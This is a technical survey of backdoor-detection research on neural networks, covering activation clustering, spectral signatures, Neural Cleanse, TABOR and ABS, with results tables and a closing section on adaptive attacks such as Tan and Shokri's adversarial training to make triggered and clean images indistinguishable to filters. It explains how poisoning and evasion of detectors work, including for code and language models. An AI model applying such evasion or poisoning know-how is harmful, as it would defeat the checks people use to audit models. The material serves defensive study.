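Chen and colleagues start from much the same observation. The network gives a clean speed limit sign and a marked stop sign the same label for different reasons. In one it recognizes a speed limit, and in the other a stop sign plus a sticker. That difference should show in the last hidden layer. Where Tran and colleagues rank the images of a class from least to most suspicious, Chen and colleagues split the class in two:

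1. The user trains a network on the suspect data.
2. She runs the training set through it and keeps the activations of the last hidden layer, sorted by label.
3. For each label, she reduces the activations to ten numbers per example, because distances mean little in a space with very many dimensions. She uses independent component analysis, which describes the data as a mixture of statistically independent signals. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well.
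4. She divides the examples into two clusters with 2-means. This algorithm places two centers, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats until nothing changes.
5. She decides whether either cluster is poison.

Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on three datasets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they put a small pattern in a corner of some images and labeled each marked digit as the next one up. In LISA, a set of American traffic signs that they grouped into five classes, they labeled stop signs that had a Post-it on them as speed limit signs. In Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labeled them negative.

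With 10% poison in MNIST, the two clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. The separation was perfect for LISA with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, and for the film reviews with 10%. In LISA, poisoning 10% or less did not produce a working backdoor. Clustering the raw pixels of the MNIST images was only 58.6% accurate, so here too the method depends on what the network has learned.

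Chen and colleagues also worried about natural subgroups within a class, so they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with marked 6s, and in another test with marked 4s, 5s and 6s together. They also poisoned the warning signs, a class that includes pedestrian crossings and dips in the road, with both stop signs and speed limit signs. Detection accuracy was at least 99.9% each time. Their explanation is that the network didn't have to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8 with the same label, but still had to tell a 6 from either of them. A marked 6 therefore keeps some of the features of a 6, and its activations are close to those of ordinary 6s.

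### Three ways to judge the clusters

The 2-means algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so the user needs a way to tell a poisoned class from a clean one that the algorithm has split. Chen and colleagues propose three methods for doing this.

In exclusionary reclassification, the user removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed examples. If they are clean, the new network should mostly give them their existing labels. If they are stop signs with the trigger added, it should mostly classify them as stop signs, because it has never learned the trigger. She counts the examples that get their own label, l, and those that get the most common other label, p. If l/p is above a threshold, normally 1, she keeps the cluster, and if it is below, she treats it as poison. She can also use the most common other label to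 identify the class the attacker took the images from.

This requires another training run, so Chen and colleagues also offer two quicker tests. One compares the sizes of the clusters. A clean class tends to split roughly in half, while a poisoned one splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. If the user believes that an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, for example, she can treat any cluster smaller than that as poison.

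The other is the silhouette score, which compares how close examples are to their own cluster and to the other one. A score near 1 means two compact groups far apart, and a score near 0 means the division is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. If a class scores above the threshold, the user treats the smaller cluster as poison.

The table gives some of their results, with the value for the poisoned class followed by the value for the same class without poison.

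| Class | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | l/p after reclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.9 |
| MNIST 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.4 |
| MNIST 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.7 |
| LISA speed limits | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.5 |
| LISA warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.8 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

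The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlap. The poisoned 2s scored 0.10, lower than the clean 1s at 0.11. With a threshold of 0.12, the user would find the poison in eight of the ten classes that Chen and colleagues tested and miss it in the 2s and the warning signs. The warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison, although Chen and colleagues write that a poisoned class always scored higher than the same class without poison. A user with a clean sample could measure what is normal for each class and set a better threshold, but the method was meant to work without a clean sample.

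The relative sizes of the clusters in poisoned and clean classes also overlap, or nearly do. With 30% poison, the smaller cluster of warning signs held 29% of its class, while the smaller cluster of clean merged digits held 30%. Only exclusionary reclassification separated all the poisoned classes from all the clean ones, by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues recommend it for automatic use.

"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" also suggests that the user inspect the clusters by eye. The average image of a poisoned cluster of 0s looks like a 9, and a mosaic of the poisoned speed-limit cluster shows stop signs with Post-its on them. For text, the user can list the main words in each cluster. In the smaller cluster of negative reviews, the top words included "travelerthehorse", "good" and "fun".

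Once she knows the source class, she can repair the network by giving the poisoned examples their correct labels and continuing to train on them. On MNIST this took 14 passes over the relabeled examples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset to train from scratch. The trigger stays in the data, but it now appears with the correct labels.

### Poison as a minority of its class

Both methods assume that most of a class is clean. The separation lemma requires this, as do the two quick tests of Chen and colleagues, which treat the smaller cluster as the poisoned one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tests what happens when the assumption is false. Tamang added a bright square to CIFAR-10 images and relabeled them until 10% of the training set was poisoned. All 5,000 poisoned images were in one class with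 5,000 clean ones, so half the class was poisoned.

The backdoor worked on 97.2% of marked images, but neither method detected it. Activation clustering flagged nothing in any of five runs. The spectral scores ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 500 poisoned images, the spectral figure had been 93%, and clustering had found 92% of them.

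Clustering probably failed because of a rule that Tamang had added. His version flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. Without that limit, or with a limit of 50%, it would flag a cluster in every clean class. Even with the rule, clustering flagged at least 1,499 images in two of five runs on unpoisoned data.

Tamang has no explanation for the failure of the spectral scores, but the formula may provide one. When half the class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the poisoned and clean images, so both groups are equally far from it along v. The score measures only distance, not which side of the average an image is on, so it can't separate the groups even though v may well be the right direction.

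An attacker who does this doubles the size of a class, and in a balanced dataset the user could see that by counting the images in each class. She would learn much less from counting in a dataset with very uneven classes, as in face recognition. The attacker could also pick a small class, where a few poisoned images make up half the class.

### Knowing how much poison to expect

A user of spectral signatures must choose how many training examples to remove. If her guess is too low, poison stays in, and if it is much too high, she needlessly loses clean data from every class. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, call it impractical to assume that she knows the right number. They studied language models that write one-sentence descriptions of Python functions. The attacker adds harmless code or odd variable names to some training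 functions and falsely describes each function as loading safely from disk. Without a defense, all nine of their attacks succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

Researchers who apply spectral signatures to code usually score examples along the top ten directions instead of one, and remove 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues tried 28 configurations against each attack, varying the number of directions, the share of data removed and the model that produces the representations. They found that the usual settings were not the best in six of the nine cases. For one trigger at 5% poison, the usual settings left the attack success rate at 100%, while the best settings reduced it to 4%. For the same type of trigger at 10% poison, even the best settings left it at 99%.

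The right settings depend on the amount of poison. At 1% poison, using ten or more directions reduced the attack success rate to 11% on average, while using one to three left it at 98%. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, though the difference was well within the uncertainty. A user who doesn't know the amount of poison can't tell which of these cases applies.

She also cannot find the best settings by trial. Le and colleagues compared settings by retraining the model after each filtering and measuring the attack success rate, which requires knowing the trigger. They looked for a measure that took less computation and found that the share of the remaining data that is clean predicts the attack success rate much better than the share of poison caught. But calculating either share requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

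Activation clustering assumes less than spectral signatures about the amount of poison. Only its relative-size test requires a limit on that amount, and a user who is able to do the extra training can reclassify instead.

### One shared trigger, and labels that are wrong

Spectral signatures uses a single direction in the representations to find poison, so it works best when all the poison lies in that direction. Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned images into two or three groups and gave each group a different colored pixel. At test time, the attacker puts all the pixels on one image. With 500 poisoned images, the attack success rate after filtering was 0.4% with one pixel, 91.4% with two and 97.0% with three. Each group shifts the representations in a different direction, so no single direction captures all the poison. Their version of activation clustering did no better, with attack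 success rates between 82% and 96% in the same three cases, even though they told it which cluster to filter. It removed images from that cluster at random, which is a harsher test of the method than deleting the whole cluster. Chen and colleagues had varied the classes that the poison came from, but they describe only one trigger per dataset.

Exclusionary reclassification also relies on the poisoned labels being wrong. It exposes a marked, mislabeled stop sign because a newly trained network classifies it as a stop sign. If the attacker marks only images that really belong to the target class, the new network will classify them as labeled, and the user will keep them.

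### Ordinary training as the thing that separates the groups

Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) and activation clustering (Chen and colleagues) both assume latent separability, meaning that the clean and poisoned examples of a class form distinct groups in representation space. They rely on the user's own training to produce these groups as a side effect of learning the trigger.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, including Mądry, who co-wrote the spectral signatures paper, argue that any defense has to make some assumption of this kind. In one example, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in a training set. The labels stayed correct and the pictures looked plausible, but the trained network then leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared. In another, they left the training set unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture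 could make an ordinary network label it "tennis ball". A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, just as a hat or a pair of antlers can be. Without assumptions about the data or the attack, a defender cannot tell which of these features an attacker planted.

They then tested both methods on CIFAR-10 against four attacks in the style of BadNets. The setup was close to that of the 2018 papers, but the results were not:

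| Share of training set poisoned | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 1.5%, another trigger | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% |
| 5%, another trigger | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% |

Each cell shows the attack success rate after the defense. Activation clustering made no real difference, and spectral signatures helped much in only one case. SPECTRE had removed nearly all the poison in its original paper's tests, but here it left attack success rates of 87.7% and 55.7% in the two cases with 1.5% poison.

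It is unclear why these figures are so much worse than those from 2018, or than Tamang's for clustering with little poison. Khaddaj and colleagues used a smaller network that trains in under a minute, and they covered random patches of the training images, a common way to improve accuracy. Their 5% was also a share of the whole dataset, about 2,500 images, while Tran and colleagues' 5% was 250 images. Any of these differences could affect how far apart the groups are. A user would not know that the filter had failed, because she would see a list of suspicious images and a retrained network that does well on clean data even if the filter had removed only clean images.

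Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, the one for which an extra training example changes the network's answers most. Their filter reduced the attack success rate to 2.3% or less in all four cases, but they trained 100,000 networks for each attack to measure feature strength.

### What the authors expected attackers to do

Two of the four reviewers asked Tran and colleagues how an attacker might get around the defense. The published paper contains no experiment on this, only a forecast. Tran and colleagues call spectral signatures "a certain barrier in the design of backdoor attacks" and write that anyone making an undetectable attack would have to rule out the signatures or argue that ordinary training never creates them.

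Chen and colleagues argue at greater length that the attacker would have to make poisoned images that activate the network in the same way as clean images of the target class. He would have to do this without knowing the architecture or the training settings, because the user chooses those in their threat model. He could borrow the techniques for making adversarial examples and adjust each training image until it produces the right activations. But the network might then memorize those images, and the trigger might not work on new ones. To be sure of success, he would have to compute a new adjustment for each input he wants misclassified, so he could no longer rely on a sticker that anyone can put on a sign. They concluded that "there is no obvious way to circumvent the defense" within their threat model, though they wanted more work on the question.

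Attacks that evade this kind of filtering appeared within a year. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* describes an attacker who also controls the training, which neither defense's threat model allows. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) needs only poisoned data. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of its 100 poisoned images, even when the defender knew which class to search.

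## Neural Cleanse, May 2019, searches a received model for a small trigger

A user who has only a finished model can't learn from fine-pruning or the two data filters whether it has a backdoor. Wang and colleagues designed Neural Cleanse for this user. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target, and the change is a rough copy of the trigger. People now call this search trigger inversion or trigger reverse-engineering.

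### One threat model for two kinds of user

Wang and colleagues treat a user who outsourced her training and one who downloaded an altered model as the same case, because both have the model, some correctly labeled images and enough computing power to test and modify it. They said in their conference talk that neither user has the attacker's poisoned samples.

In their main experiments, though, Wang and colleagues ran the search on the clean training set, which someone who downloaded a model may not have. They then repeated the detection tests with half of the test images and still distinguished all the backdoored models from the clean ones.

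Wang and colleagues also offer ways to repair a model with a backdoor, because a user who finds one may be unable to reject the model and use another. She may have an unusual task that no other service can handle, or may depend on one company's model for transfer learning.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker's trigger works on images of every class, that it is small so that people don't notice it, and that the attacker puts backdoors into only a minority of the labels, because each extra one makes discovery more likely. The attacker may use several triggers for the same label.

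### Searching for the smallest trigger

Let δₜ be the size of the smallest change that sends all images to label t. If the attacker has planted a trigger for t, δₜ can't be larger than that trigger, because the trigger is itself such a change. For a label i without a backdoor, the change has to override whatever the image shows, which should take many more pixels. So Wang and colleagues expect

δₜ ≤ |trigger| ≪ δᵢ

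for every label i without a backdoor. The first inequality holds for a trigger of any size, as long as it works on all images. The second holds only if the attacker has chosen a small one.

The search describes a trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a color for every pixel, and a mask m, which determines how much of the pattern shows. Applying the trigger turns the pixel in row i and column j into

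x′ᵢⱼ = (1 − mᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ · Δᵢⱼ

Where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was, and where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image. Earlier attacks used only these two values, but the search also allows values in between so that it can adjust the mask gradually.

For a given label t, the algorithm starts from some mask and pattern and changes them step by step to minimize

Σ L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

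The sum is over the user's clean images, f is the network, and L is the loss on one image. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to t. The second term penalizes large triggers. In it, |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values, so a solid 4×4 square has a norm of 16. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the algorithm keeps adjusting it so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

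The user runs this search once for every label and gets a reversed trigger and its norm each time. Some pattern always works, even for a label without a backdoor, so she has to decide whether the smallest norm is suspiciously small.

### The anomaly index

Wang and colleagues make that decision with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The user takes the median of all the norms, works out how far each norm is from it, and takes the median of those distances. A few extreme values hardly affect the result, whereas they could greatly inflate a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a label is

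|norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. The user treats a label as a target label if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

As an invented example, suppose a model has ten labels and the search returns masks with norms of 14, 62, 70, 75, 80, 85, 88, 90, 95 and 101. The median is 82.5. The distances from it, in order, are 2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 7.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 18.5, 20.5 and 68.5, so the MAD is 10. The label with a norm of 14 has an index of 68.5 / 14.8, or about 4.6, and the user finds the backdoor.

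Suppose the attacker used a larger trigger, and the smallest version of it that works has a norm of 60. The median and the MAD don't change, but the index is now 22.5 / 14.8, or about 1.5. The user concludes that the model is clean, even though the search has found a working copy of the trigger and its label still has the smallest norm of the ten. In this model, any backdoor whose reversed trigger has a norm above about 53 would pass. The test therefore depends on triggers being small, and a better search would not change that.

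### Six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and a clean version of each. They trained four of the backdoored models themselves, following BadNets, with a white square covering roughly 1% of the image as the trigger. These four classify handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces from two collections (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two are face-recognition models from the researchers who developed the trojaning attack. One has a square as its trigger and the other a watermark, each covering 7% of the image.

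The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones. The table compares the original triggers with the reverse-engineered ones.

| Model | Labels | Norm of original trigger | Norm of reversed trigger | Clean labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
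| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse treats an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is backdoored. This is an overstatement, because the percentage describes how rarely a normal distribution produces a value so far from its center, and a label can have an unusually small norm for reasons other than a backdoor.

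The 23 false alarms on YouTube Face may come from testing so many labels. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which would be about 29 of the 1,282 labels without a backdoor. But the clean version of the same model had no false alarms, so chance may not fully explain them. Wang and colleagues say that false alarms do little harm, since the flagged labels are easier to attack than the rest, and repairing them as well lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The true target also had the smallest norm in all six models, so a user with 24 flagged labels could start with the one that has the smallest norm.

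In the four BadNets-style models, the reversed trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the two trojan models, the reversed triggers appeared elsewhere and looked different. One was about 11 times smaller than the original square, and the other was six times smaller than the original watermark. Wang and colleagues think that the trojaning attack affects other neurons besides the ones it targets in retraining, so a wide range of patterns can activate the backdoor. The search then returns the smallest of these patterns. This made the backdoors easier to detect, because triggers covering 7% of the image had much smaller equivalents.

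The search is slow when a model has many labels. It took 14.6 seconds per label for YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours, and could take up to 17 days for the trojan models. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a short search on every label first, since the ranking of the norms settles after about ten rounds. They then ran the full search only on the 100 labels with the smallest norms and on 100 random ones, to estimate the MAD. For YouTube Face, this reduced the time to 1.3 hours and the false alarms to nine, and it still found the target.

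### Repairing the model with the reversed trigger

A reversed trigger also lets the user test a repair, which she could not do with fine-pruning. Wang and colleagues used the reversed trigger in three ways.

Neural Cleanse's first defense against a backdoor it has found is a filter for incoming images. Neural Cleanse compared neuron activations on clean images and on images with the reverse-engineered trigger, and found that the 1% of neurons with the biggest difference were enough to activate the backdoor. The filter rejects any image that activates these neurons too strongly. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in the BadNets-style models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two trojan models.

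She can also prune those neurons, starting with the ones that differ most, until the model stops responding to the reversed trigger. In the last convolutional layer of the BadNets-style models, removing at most 8% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate to below 1%, and accuracy fell by less than 0.8%. The effect on accuracy depended on the layer. In the second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face model, which has only 160 neurons, pruning reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%.

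Pruning did not work well on the trojan square. After Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons, the reversed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3%. A user who tested the repaired model with her reversed trigger would think the backdoor was almost gone. In the two trojan models, the lists of the most important neurons for each trigger were mostly different. Only 10% to 12% of the neurons on either list were on both, compared with 58% to 89% in the BadNets-style models.

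The third repair, unlearning, was the most successful. The user puts the reversed trigger on some clean training images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained for one pass over a tenth of the original training data, or all of it for PubFig, with the trigger on 20% of the images.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
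|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 78.8% |

These success rates were measured with the original trigger, so unlearning worked even where the reversed trigger looked nothing like it. The reversed trigger mattered mainly for the BadNets-style models, because retraining on clean images alone largely removed the trojan backdoors.

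### Where Wang and colleagues found the limits

Wang and colleagues also tested backdoors that break their assumptions. Changing the trigger's appearance made little difference. The method found every backdoor when they replaced the white square with a square of random colors in all four BadNets-style models, and when they tried triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs.

Trigger size mattered much more. Neural Cleanse enlarged the white square on 32×32-pixel traffic sign images from 4×4 to 16×16. Once the square was larger than 14×14, or 19% of the image, its norm was too close to those of the clean labels and the anomaly index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Neural Cleanse attributes the difference to the number of labels. When a model has more labels, it usually takes a larger change to make it assign all images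 to a label without a backdoor, so a larger trigger still stands out. A user with a ten-label model has less protection than one with a thousand labels, and the attacker knows how many labels there are.

An attacker can also hide a small trigger by adding others for different labels. In the invented example, suppose the labels with norms of 62, 70, 75 and 80 also have backdoors, which reduce their norms to 15, 16, 17 and 18. Half of the labels then have small norms, so the median falls to 51.5, the MAD rises to 36.5, and the smallest norm has an index of only 0.7. Detection on traffic signs became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 labels had backdoors. The method could handle backdoors in up to three of ten labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face.

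Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker would avoid using many backdoors. Yet in three of their four models, they could plant one for every label without reducing accuracy. The search still found a reversed trigger with a smaller norm for every label with a backdoor than for any label without one. A cautious user could inspect the reversed triggers herself, or skip the test and unlearn all of them. When all 43 traffic-sign labels had backdoors, unlearning every reversed trigger reduced the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

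Several triggers for one label cause a different problem because a search returns only one of them. Wang and colleagues tested nine triggers on the traffic signs, each a white square in a different position, all with the same target label. The first round of detection and unlearning removed one trigger, but after three rounds none of the nine worked on more than 5% of images.

The hardest case is a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from chosen classes. The standard search misses it because no small change sends all images to the target label. Wang and colleagues therefore searched every pair of source and target labels separately, using only images from the source class. This found a backdoor for a single pair of digits in MNIST. But a model with 43 labels has 1,806 such pairs, and one with 1,283 has more than 1.6 million. They suggested a divide-and-conquer algorithm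 that would need far fewer searches but left it for future work. An attack called TaCT soon used source-specific triggers.

### TABOR adds assumptions about shape and position

Guo and colleagues (2019), a separate group from Wang's, kept the search and the outlier test in *TABOR* but changed what each measures. They had noticed three kinds of wrong answer. Some reversed triggers were very large or scattered across the image. Others covered the main object, so the model misread a sign because the trigger hid it. Others covered the real trigger but included many extra pixels.

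TABOR adds four penalties to the loss:

- a penalty on the size of the mask, and on any color in the pattern outside it
- a penalty on scatter, which adds up the squared differences between neighboring values, so that one solid patch costs less than many specks
- L(f(x ⊙ (1 − m)), y), the loss on the correct label y after the algorithm has cut the masked area out of the image, which is high if the trigger hides the object
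- L(f(m ⊙ Δ), t), the loss on the target label t when the network sees only the trigger, which discourages pixels that don't contribute to the effect

Here ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The user scores each label using the same ideas. The score is lower, and so more suspicious, if the trigger is small and compact, if it works on many images, if the model still recognizes images with the trigger area cut out, and if the important pixels of triggered images alone are enough to produce the target label. The MAD test then flags unusually low scores instead of unusually low norms.

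These penalties make sense only for certain triggers. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image. They argue that a trigger in the middle might cover something important and that real attackers prefer simple patterns. But an attacker could use an irregular pattern or place the trigger over the object. They also say that the user needs only the model's output probabilities, but the search uses gradients, which normally can't be computed without the weights.

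They tested 20 combinations of trigger shape, corner and size on German traffic signs and 20 on larger images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. They report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and also raised a false alarm on a clean model, while TABOR told backdoored models from clean ones in every setting. But in the backdoored models, TABOR usually also flagged some labels that the backdoor did not target.

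The triggers TABOR reconstructed were mostly closer to the originals than those from Neural Cleanse. On a scale where 1 means a perfect overlap, TABOR scored 0.97 for an 8×8 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, and Neural Cleanse scored 0.58. For a 60×60 black square in the same corner of the ImageNet photographs, TABOR scored 0.84 and Neural Cleanse scored 0.05. When the trigger was a Firefox logo on these photographs, TABOR never scored above 0.42.

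Guo and colleagues' results for Neural Cleanse are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who had detected white squares of up to 14×14 pixels in models for the same traffic signs. Wang and colleagues had also disabled nine triggers for one label in three rounds. When Guo and colleagues planted two, TABOR and Neural Cleanse each found one. After the model unlearned it, TABOR found the other on traffic signs but not on ImageNet, and Neural Cleanse found it on neither.

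### ABS looks for suspicious neurons first

Chance may explain some of these differences, because the search starts from random values. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on a model with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target label. Neural Cleanse returned something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a pattern that looked like a wing in the other 40%. For the label "deer", which had no backdoor, it returned something like antlers. The search doesn't distinguish such natural features of a class from a trigger.

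Several members of this group had designed the trojaning attack, in which the trigger works through chosen neurons. ABS, short for artificial brain stimulation, begins by looking for such neurons:

1. The user runs one clean image per label through the model and records the activations.
2. She picks a neuron and varies its activation while holding the others in its layer fixed. She watches how the model's score for each label changes.
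3. She looks for neurons that strongly raise the score of one label, whichever image she started from, and do not raise another label nearly as much. She keeps the ten best candidates.
4. For each candidate, she searches for a mask and pattern that activate that neuron strongly, change the other neurons in the layer as little as possible and stay below a maximum size.
5. She tests each pattern on images that she did not use in the search. If it sends nearly all of them to one label, she treats the model as backdoored.

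Step 4 is needed because step 2 sets activations directly, and some of those values may never occur in practice. In an ordinary network, many neurons respond to the same parts of an image, so it is hard to activate one strongly without affecting the rest. Liu and colleagues expect a backdoor neuron to be more independent, since the trigger has to work on any image.

Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. The reversed trigger worked on every test image in most of the backdoored models and on at least 77% of images in the rest. In clean models, the best "trigger" usually worked on far fewer images, but it reached 80% in two kinds of network. Some of these triggers again looked like antlers, so ABS did not fully solve that problem. They also scanned 30 models from a public collection. One age-estimation model put 88% of faces carrying the reversed trigger in the 25–32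 group, compared with at most 57% for the other 14 age models. The researchers could not tell whether someone had planted a backdoor or the model was just faulty.

Neural Cleanse detected 60% to 73% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models when the triggers covered about 6% of the image and it had all 50,000 training images. With one image per label, as ABS had, it detected 7% to 27%. With so few images, it can often find a small pattern that happens to work on all of them. In another test on CIFAR-10, it found all triggers covering up to 4% of the image and none covering more than 6%. This limit is much lower than the 18% that Wang and colleagues reported for MNIST, which also has ten labels.

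The same comparison gives ABS scores of 98% to 100% for these triggers, but those are the average share of images on which its reversed triggers worked, while the figures for Neural Cleanse are the share of models in which it found the target label. The comparison of running times isn't entirely fair either. Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse label by label on a face model with 2,622 labels and stopped it after 96 hours, whereas Wang and colleagues had used their shortcut on models of that size.

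ABS doesn't compare the sizes of reversed triggers across labels, so a large trigger no longer has to stand out to be detected. But the user has to choose the maximum size in step 4, and the method works poorly if she sets it too low. The table gives the average share of images on which the reversed triggers worked, by size of the real trigger.

| Maximum size in the search | 2% trigger | 6% trigger | 14% trigger | 25% trigger |
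|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 100% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 75% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues used a maximum of 6% in all their other experiments, where most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the image. A real user doesn't know the trigger's size. She could set the maximum at 25% to be safe, but that leaves more room for wings and antlers in a clean model. Liu and colleagues did not measure how many more false alarms this would cause.

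ABS also assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues tried to break this assumption by training models to spread the backdoor over many neurons or to keep activations similar with and without the trigger. ABS could still detect these models by examining 40 candidate neurons instead of ten. Liu and colleagues stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 3%, and they thought attackers might find better methods. ABS found nine of ten source-specific backdoors, but it needed extra images and raised a false alarm for "deer" in clean models.

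The method extends to some triggers without a fixed pixel pattern. Liu and colleagues' triggers were two Instagram filters that change the colors of a whole photograph. Neural Cleanse detected only 17% to 33% of these backdoors, since no small patch has the same effect. ABS replaced the mask and pattern with a simple transformation of the image, and the filters it reverse-engineered worked on at least 90% of test images. This approach works only for filters that such a transformation can imitate.

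### Trigger inversion in later competitions

From 2020, a US intelligence research program called TrojAI had teams compete to detect backdoors in finished models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion arguably its most successful approach, especially as the models became larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, was faster but worked best on small models. The program also found that ordinary training often creates "natural Trojans", shortcuts like the antlers that nobody planted but an attacker could exploit.

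The assumption that triggers are small has held up less well. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which presents a defense for models that match images with text, links the mask-size test directly to the assumption that triggers cover few pixels, and many later attackers have used triggers that are faint, spread over the whole image or different for each input. Detection is harder still in language models, for which Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods obsolete because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

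## From 2019, malicious trainers design models to pass inspection

Most of the attackers in the first tests of Neural Cleanse and the two data filters did not know which defense they would face. A trainer in the received-model setting can run every published defense on his own model before he delivers it, and change the loss, the data or the weights if the model fails. An attack designed with knowledge of the defense is called an adaptive attack. Liu and colleagues had already tried one, the pruning-aware attack, on their own method, and from 2019 other researchers tried them on the other defenses.

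### Making clean and triggered images look alike inside the network

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and the pruning step of Neural Cleanse all rely on a difference between the activations of clean and triggered images. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, published in May 2019, Tan and Shokri train the network to remove that difference.

They treat the network as two parts. The first part, H, turns an image x into its representation H(x), and the second turns the representation into a label. They then add a small separate network, the discriminator D, which receives H(x) and guesses whether x carries the trigger. The two networks train against each other. The discriminator's weights change so as to reduce

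L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

and the classifier's weights change so as to reduce

L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

Here B(x) is 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 otherwise, L_D is the discriminator's loss, and λ is the weight of the extra term. L is the ordinary loss, with y as the correct label for a clean image and the target label for a triggered one. Because of the minus sign, the classifier's total loss falls as the discriminator's loss rises. If training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish triggered images from clean ones, and a defense that uses the same representations shouldn't be able to either.

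The backdoor can survive this because the filters compare only images with the same label. A triggered image can have much the same representation as a clean image of the target class, and the later layers will then give it the target label.

Tan and Shokri put a white 4×4 square on 5% of the training images and tested two network designs, VGG and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The table shows the attack success rate after each filter removed suspicious images and a new network trained on the rest.

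| Data and network | Spectral signatures, ordinary attack | Spectral signatures, adaptive attack | Activation clustering, ordinary attack | Activation clustering, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |
| Traffic signs, DenseNet | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

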